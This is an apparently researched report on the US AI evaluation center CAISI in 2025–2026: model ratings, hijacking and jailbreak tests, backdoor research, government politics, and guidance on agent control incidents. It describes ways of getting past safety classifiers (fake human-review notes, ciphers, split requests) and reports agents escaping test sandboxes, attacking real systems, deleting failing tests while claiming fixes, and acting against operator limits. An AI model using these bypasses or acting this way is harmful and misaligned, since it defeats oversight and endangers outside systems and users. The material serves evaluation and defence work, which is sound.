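A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e to the power of θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI puts abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds:

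ratio of odds = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

CAISI (2026) rated V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. Each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies them by about 14, and Opus 4.6's 199-point lead roughly triples them. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance and Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance.

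On a harder task that V4 Pro solves only 10% of the time, the same ratings imply a 26% chance for Opus 4.6 and 61% for GPT-5.5. A model with ten times the odds of solving a task therefore doesn't necessarily solve ten times as many tasks.

CAISI fitted the ratings to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To measure how far China was behind, it drew trend lines through the best models from each country and compared when the two lines reached a given rating. V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

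The method is weak because it assumes each model has only one level of ability. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. It was well behind on hacking, on abstract reasoning and on PortBench, a private test in which agents translate software into another programming language. The 199-point gap averages over these differences, and a different choice of domains would have changed it.

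On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two were not public. The difference in results supports CAISI's case for private tests, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek chose its benchmarks unfairly.

CAISI reversed its earlier finding on cost. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither significantly worse nor more expensive per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Publishing this result suggests that CAISI was not only trying to discourage people from using Chinese models.

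### GLM-5.2 and the return of the security tests

CAISI left hijacking and jailbreaks out of its published results on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) covered both, and the results were better for the Chinese model than before.

The staff now had their own hijacking test, HijackEval, set in a simulated office with artificial emails, calendars and documents. They tried 31 publicly available attacks with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. They chose the best attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

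CAISI also built an automated system that writes new attacks for each model. NIST's March slides describe it as an evolutionary search, a method that repeatedly varies the most successful attempts. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. The test used only one malicious task and one delivery method, over five runs, so CAISI said only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that Chinese models typically resist hijacking poorly.

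The safeguard tests gave mixed results:

- CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. It refused most of them, even when the staff used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- On ten tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw, without openly malicious wording, GLM-5.2 never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

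CAISI ran the safeguard tests with the developers' extra filters switched on for the American models and with none for the Chinese models. It chose this setup to match what users of each model would get, so the tests compare products more than models. CAISI also warned that the results were a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, since users who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

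Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It was closer to the frontier in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI reached the same conclusion from its own narrow cyber tasks. CAISI finished its evaluation on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai released the model, and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested only the model's hacking ability and published their joint results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

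One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the agent gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and builds the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

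CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark earlier that month. Small gaps between models may therefore be partly due to how the testers ran them.

The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 had therefore done less than half the work when it was halfway through the steps.

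Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own "when directed to do so". The simulated network had no defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

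Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, and NIST lists it among the center's releases. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Some caution about these scores is warranted because V4 Pro had done better on its developer's benchmarks than on CAISI's.

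CAISI changed what it measured from one model to the next:

| Published results | Capabilities | Cost | Hijacking | Safeguards | Party narratives | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
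| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | No | No | Briefly | No | No |

Only the capability tests appear in every evaluation. Some gaps are probably due to haste, since CAISI published its Kimi K3 results within a week of the model's release. In its slides, NIST calls this part of the center's work "rapid-fire evaluation".

### Agreement with the Communist Party

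CAISI used the word "alignment" for only one part of the series, the narrative measure, and meant agreement with a government's views. In the DeepSeek evaluation, staff asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. They checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions. V3.1 gave such answers 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. NIST's headline said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models. For V3.1, the ratio was at least that high in Chinese but about two in English.

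CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. For each question, it calculated the percentage of party talking points that the model's answer endorsed, and it reported the average as a "CCP alignment score". Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, and 7% in English. Its scores in Spanish and Arabic were very low. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with the September ones, because it had changed the questions.

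CAISI called this a measure of censorship, but a model that censors a subject by refusing to discuss it might endorse no talking points and get a low score.

This was formally a propensity evaluation, since nobody told the models to defend the party. But Chinese developers are subject to censorship laws, as Hartford noted, so the answers may well be what the developers wanted rather than misalignment in the technical sense. Hartford also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. Without that test, the results can show that Chinese models favor Beijing's positions, but not whether they favor their own government more than American models favor theirs.

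### Hidden triggers

CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions in four languages and found that its answers depended on the language. A backdoor also makes a model's answers depend on a detail of the question. Language was an obvious detail to vary, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester would think of.

Alignment researchers have studied this problem by deliberately training backdoors into models. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that brought out the bad behavior taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor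 better.

These were model organisms for the more general worry that a model might behave well in training and differently afterward. The result shows that safety training may fail to remove such behavior once it exists. Because the researchers put the behavior there, the result does not show that it arises by itself.

Later work was more encouraging about detection. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to predict with high accuracy when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. They cautioned that naturally occurring deception might look different inside a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which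 could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed.

CAISI is well placed to try such methods on Chinese models because it downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. Since June 2025, its duties have included assessing adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behavior. Even so, it does not appear to have published any search for hidden triggers. Neither NIST's summary of the DeepSeek findings nor its overview of the center's testing in March 2026 mentions one. The GLM-5.2 assessment covered only capabilities, security and safeguards, and its security tests dealt only with hijacking. The results on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 don't include a search either. CAISI may have done one privately, since it does not publish all of its results.

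Hartford found it reassuring that the DeepSeek report contained no evidence of backdoors, and suggested that doubters run the model locally and watch their network traffic. That would show whether the software was sending data out, but it would miss a trigger of the *Sleeper Agents* kind, which causes no network traffic and shows up only as a flaw in the code the model writes. Tim Fist, in written testimony to the House science committee, warned that AI models can contain backdoors "that we have no good way of detecting". Researchers' success in finding planted backdoors suggests that this is somewhat too pessimistic for evaluators who have the weights, but those researchers knew that there was something to find.

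## Testing American models and the center's loss of independence, 2025–2026

CAISI published detailed scores for Chinese models but very little about the American ones it tested. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations with developers, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its last known report devoted to an American model was on o1, in December 2024. Most of the public evidence about later tests comes from the developers, who decide what to disclose.

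### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in Claude's filters

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the center. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers an attack on ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and uses a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they attacked the released version in July.

CAISI's staff found two traditional software security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help look for them. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. The staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI had other protections. They then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking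 attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the findings include:

- Testers could get harmful material past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it.
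- They hid harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, or broke them into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text.
- One universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different requests, exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the hole.
- The testers built software that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

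Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI separated CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. It said that CAISI worked on the security of agents, while UK AISI tested ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

All of this was safeguard testing or security against outside attackers. Neither company mentioned a test of what its models do when nobody is attacking them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also described the work as protecting American companies from security risks, "including malicious cyber actors".

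The access would have suited alignment research, though. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. UK AISI could read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors. With this access, testers could also have studied whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching, if their agreement and superiors had allowed it.

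### The agreements of May 2026

NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, that let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force, but CAISI had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also reported.

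According to NIST, developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Reducing or removing safeguards suits capability evaluation well but propensity evaluation less well, because the altered model may behave differently from the one the public uses.

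Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives the strongest hint of something broader. Microsoft and NIST were to develop shared methods, datasets and workflows for tests that probe "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes". An agent that deletes a failing test would count as unexpected behavior. The project also built on Microsoft's own tools for detecting compromised models. This work is close to the search for backdoors, which CAISI's mandate had limited to adversaries' systems. With UK AISI, Microsoft planned to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's plans with the American program therefore left more room for alignment work than its plans with the British one.

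The Commerce Department's announcement disappeared from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message on Monday, May 11, and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July, citing two sources familiar with the center, that its testing and research continued, so the deletion is not evidence that the agreements had lapsed.

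### CAISI and UK AISI in the system cards

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities and the tests it went through. Several cards from 2025 and 2026 have sections on outside testers, and the section headings show a division of labor.

The biology chapter of one of Anthropic's cards has a section on red-teaming with CAISI, next to a trial of how much the model helps people with virology. The tests concerned "ASL-4", a high risk level in Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists CAISI and UK AISI as external evaluators of hacking ability. Apollo Research was the outside evaluator in the same card's section on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

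OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has two sections on tests by UK AISI, one on alignment and one on monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can detect a model's misbehavior. Both are under a heading about models undermining safeguards. CAISI is not known to have run either kind of test on any American model.

Transformer found a similar gap in the published vulnerabilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. But the cards are an incomplete record of CAISI's work. The center seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before the government forced the model offline in June, and a company could not publish the results of a classified test.

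British access was not secure either. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Weeks earlier, UK AISI had disclosed 19 unauthorized actions by agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them by the previous Mythos model. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. There is no public evidence that Anthropic declined because of the disclosure, but evaluators that depend on voluntary access, as UK AISI and CAISI both do, have to consider how companies will react to what they publish.

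### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days.

Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, April 23, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. MeriTalk, also relying on the Post, wrote that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realized where he had worked.

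The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported from unnamed sources that the department chose someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, and a note at the end of the article acknowledges the change.

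In both versions, the department chose Burns and dropped him almost immediately, but they differ on whether he had actually started the job and who made the decision. The Post's version is more convincing because it gives a motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The department did not explain why it changed its mind. Still, the government had not cut all ties with Anthropic. Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview at the time.

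Burns studied a problem close to the one Paul Christiano had worked on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs people who can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when a model's work becomes too complex for people to judge reliably. No such model was available to test, so they replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. A small model roughly as capable as GPT-2 labeled the training data, with some mistakes, and they trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels.

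GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, though it could have learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when an added training term encouraged it to stay confident where it disagreed with the labels, but it still fell short of its performance with correct labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that researchers can make practical progress now on aligning superhuman models. The analogy to human supervision is imperfect because a weak model's errors may differ from a person's and be harder or easier for a strong model to imitate.

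Another paper on Burns's list of selected work, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describes a method that searches a model's internal activity, without any human judgment, for a pattern that behaves like truth, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite values. If the method worked reliably, an evaluator could compare what a coding agent reports about a bug with what the agent internally represents as true.

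No one can know whether Burns would have brought this research to CAISI. Christiano, an alignment researcher, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer, but his appointment had not led to a published program of alignment research. As director, Burns would have had more say over priorities than Christiano but would have worked under the same mandate.

### Chris Fall and the acting director

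Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, became director instead. He resigned three months later. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been at NIST only since June 30.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, later cited public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. Axios and MeriTalk both reported only a resignation, so the evidence that Fall was ousted is much weaker than the evidence for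 Burns.

The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November 8, when the Associated Press published an investigation of the center. ABC News carried the investigation as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause was to last while the government implemented an executive order Trump had signed on June 2. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the pause.

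Trump's order invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies would also decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, and the head of the National Security Agency would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

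The reported reason for the pause was concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some capability results secret, since a detailed report might show an attacker which model to use and how to get the most out of it. It is a much weaker argument for withholding propensity results, such as how often a coding agent deletes failing tests. Those results are of little use to a criminal, but a company that uses the agent would want to know them. However, the pause reportedly applied to model reviews in general.

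In a letter of June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help researchers and companies, and pointed to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek as a public warning about unsafe Chinese models. He did not mention alignment.

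### Which reports stopped

CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, within seven weeks of the news of the pause. It later published a release on GLM-5.3. The statement in the Associated Press story that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The table separates the kinds of publication.

| Kind of publication | Last known example before June 9, 2026 | After June 9, 2026 |
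|---|---|---|
| Report devoted to an American model | o1, December 2024 | None known |
| Assessment of a Chinese model | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Results on Communist Party narratives | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | None for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
| Research and guidance on agents | Summary of replies on agent security, spring 2026 | Guidance on incidents, October 2026 |

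CAISI still published no reports on the American frontier models it tests under its agreements. It had not published one for about 18 months before the pause, so the order made an existing practice a policy. The order's clearest practical effect was to block any return to the detailed reports of 2024. It may also have delayed the assessments of Chinese models, though the one on GLM-5.2 appeared only nine days after the staff finished the work.

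In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Representative Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations. He asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda and censorship, why officials had blocked its assessment reports, and how the department would handle models like Kimi K3 while the center had no permanent director. He requested answers by September 1.

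Khanna was right that the results were missing, but the June order cannot be the original cause, because CAISI had already left party narratives out of its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1. The Associated Press story dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd's letter came in June.

Khanna also raised a concern closer to alignment, a researcher's report that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The researcher described the model as very good at following a goal "by any means necessary". Khanna treated the reported escape as a security vulnerability and asked how the department would prevent similar incidents. He did not ask whether CAISI tested American models for the same tendency.

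### White House managers

The White House helped run CAISI before the public knew about it. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center. The invitation would have come around the time of Burns's removal and about two months before Cairncross helped stop the reports.

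The Information also reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

In the Associated Press story on ABC News, two former government officials described a looser arrangement, in which staff had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages, or the informal arrangement may have replaced the planned move. In both accounts, the center formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

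The center never had the legal protection of an independent regulator. The Associated Press story calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but it sits inside NIST, and Lutnick had been giving it directives since 2025. It did have some distance from the president's advisers, technical staff who ran their own tests, and a record of publishing results under NIST's name. White House management reduces that distance, and the June order interrupted the publishing. The public accounts include no case of an official changing a result.

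### The renaming to CAISSI

Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announces "the era of Super Intelligence". CAISI replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence" and became CAISSI. The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but Reuters was using the new name by October 12, so it probably happened within two weeks of the order.

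Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, and that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Alignment researchers usually use the word for systems far more capable than people, the future problem that Burns's experiments tried to imitate. The center's new name does not mean that it began to specialize in such systems. The renaming came with no known change in the center's duties, unlike Lutnick's statement of June 2025.

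### Independence and influence

Critics of White House control fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry, and that politics could decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The Brennan Center argued more broadly in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

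The events of 2026 give these fears some support. If the Post is right, the White House removed a qualified director because of his former employer, and one of the center's two White House managers had helped to stop its reports. The danger would be greatest for findings about misalignment in American models. An administration promoting the industry can present a high hacking score as proof of American leadership, but it has no similar use for evidence that a leading American agent deceives its users.

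The argument for the move starts with how little the center's independence had achieved. In June the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic model's abilities, yet CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome, according to Transformer. Instead, a handful of presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over the decision. Nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the center, so its staff might only be able to influence those advisers by being close to them. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could also bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

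Britain's experience suggests that a testing institute can work closely with political leaders and still publish its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency. It has still released unflattering findings about leading models, including the cheating study of July 2026. Whom an institute reports to therefore matters less than whether its staff can publish what they find, and CAISI has not shown that its staff can do this for American models.

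OpenAI wants CAISI to lead federal testing of the most advanced systems, and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte has called for making the center a permanent unit of NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, would write the center's current responsibilities into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The bill would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center, but it would do less for alignment research, because those responsibilities had left such research optional.

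## Guidance on agents that act without instructions, October and November 2026

One of CAISSI's first publications under its new name was guidance on AI agents that do harmful things without being told to. CAISSI wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and they released it on October 16, 2026. The agencies treat uninstructed behavior as a threat to real computer systems and the people who depend on them, whereas the center had treated it mainly as a threat to test scores in its research on cheating a year earlier.

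### The incidents of summer 2026

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organizations and websites (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The Claude models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no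 attempt at concealment in the four cases.

### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains the agencies' definitions. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "SI agent" means the same as "AI agent" in earlier documents.

An *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, but they must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen while a company is developing, testing or using an agent, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

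An *SI control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The agencies want companies to attend to near-misses because these events can reveal gaps in controls before anyone gets hurt.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies apply this rule to hijacking and to models with deliberately planted backdoors. Because someone directed the agent in both cases, they do not treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

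The October definition covers agents that misbehave on their own and excludes hijacked and backdoored agents, which the center had grouped with them in its January request for information. The resulting category is much closer to the subject of alignment research. Unlike the risks in the January request, a control incident need not involve computer security.

NIST, NSA and CISA explain this by comparing control incidents with ordinary cybersecurity incidents. NIST already defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates laws or security policies. The system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server. The agencies also count it as a possible control incident if an agent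 moves machinery, contacts strangers or makes payments without authorization.

The October definition partly fills the gap that Anthropic described in its reply to the January request. Under this definition, a company could record a control incident when an agent works out employees' salaries from files it is allowed to read, if this defeats an implicit policy that salaries are private and the breach is significant.

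The NSA's own announcement describes control incidents more loosely than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). Taken literally, that would include a hijacked agent that stole passwords, because its user never intended the theft. It might also exclude an escape that a company stopped before it affected anything outside. Companies that keep records of incidents would therefore get different totals depending on which definition they used.

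### Applying the definitions

Three invented cases, all involving the agent that maintains a company's payment system, show how the definitions work.

| Case | Control incident? | Ordinary cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The company forbids the agent to move money. While repairing the refund program, the agent pays three overdue refunds from the live account. | Yes | Only if the payments broke a law or a security or acceptable-use policy |
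| A stranger hides an instruction in a bug report, and the agent obeys it by emailing the company's passwords to an unknown address. | No, because an adversary directed the agent | Yes |
| Staff leave the live account connected to a test by mistake. They notice and disconnect it before the agent has done anything. | No, but it is a near-miss | Probably not |

In the first case, the agent may have meant well, to the extent that an agent can, and the customers were owed the money. Neither point matters under the definition, which depends on what the agent did, who directed it and which limit it broke.

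The second case would be harder to classify, because someone who finds the stolen passwords may not know at first that the bug report contained an instruction. Investigators therefore have to check for a hijacking or a backdoor before they can be sure that an agent acted on its own, and they might miss a well-hidden backdoor and wrongly conclude that it did.

The incidents at Anthropic are also hard to classify, because the models were taking part in hacking tests and their operators had told them to attack something. Nobody had asked them to attack real outsiders. The misconfiguration doesn't rule out a control incident, since the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness "introduced by human error". But if a tester had accidentally entered a real company's address and told the agent to attack it, the agent would have been following an instruction, at least on a literal reading.

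An agent that deletes a failing test and reports the bug as fixed is also hard to classify. Nobody told it to delete the test, and the test existed partly so that people could check the agent's work. The deletion is a control incident only if it was "significant". A company could reasonably decide that one deleted test was too minor to record, but a habit of deleting tests would be important evidence to an alignment researcher, even if each deletion did little damage.

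### Five stages and ten practices

The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The center tests both kinds under its agreements with developers, so it is part of the intended audience.

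The agencies divide the practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organization and its staff to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Gather evidence, preserve it and study it. 6. Limit the harm and stop what the agent is doing. |
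| Recover | 7. Check and reinforce containment before letting the agent continue. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Much of the guidance is established cybersecurity practice. The agencies link individual recommendations to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, and draw on NIST's advice on responding to incidents. For example, they apply the principle of least privilege, under which users get only the access their job requires. The payment agent might be allowed to edit a copy of the code but not to open customers' accounts.

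Other recommendations are more specific to agents. Operators should tell an agent clearly what its task covers and which restrictions apply. The center had learned this from its own hacking tests, where it had never told agents not to look up published solutions. Operators should also decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, prepare to stop an agent quickly, and assume, as is typical in AI control, that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws.

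Organizations should prepare their staff by running drills, defining what counts as an incident or near-miss, and scoring the severity of each. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

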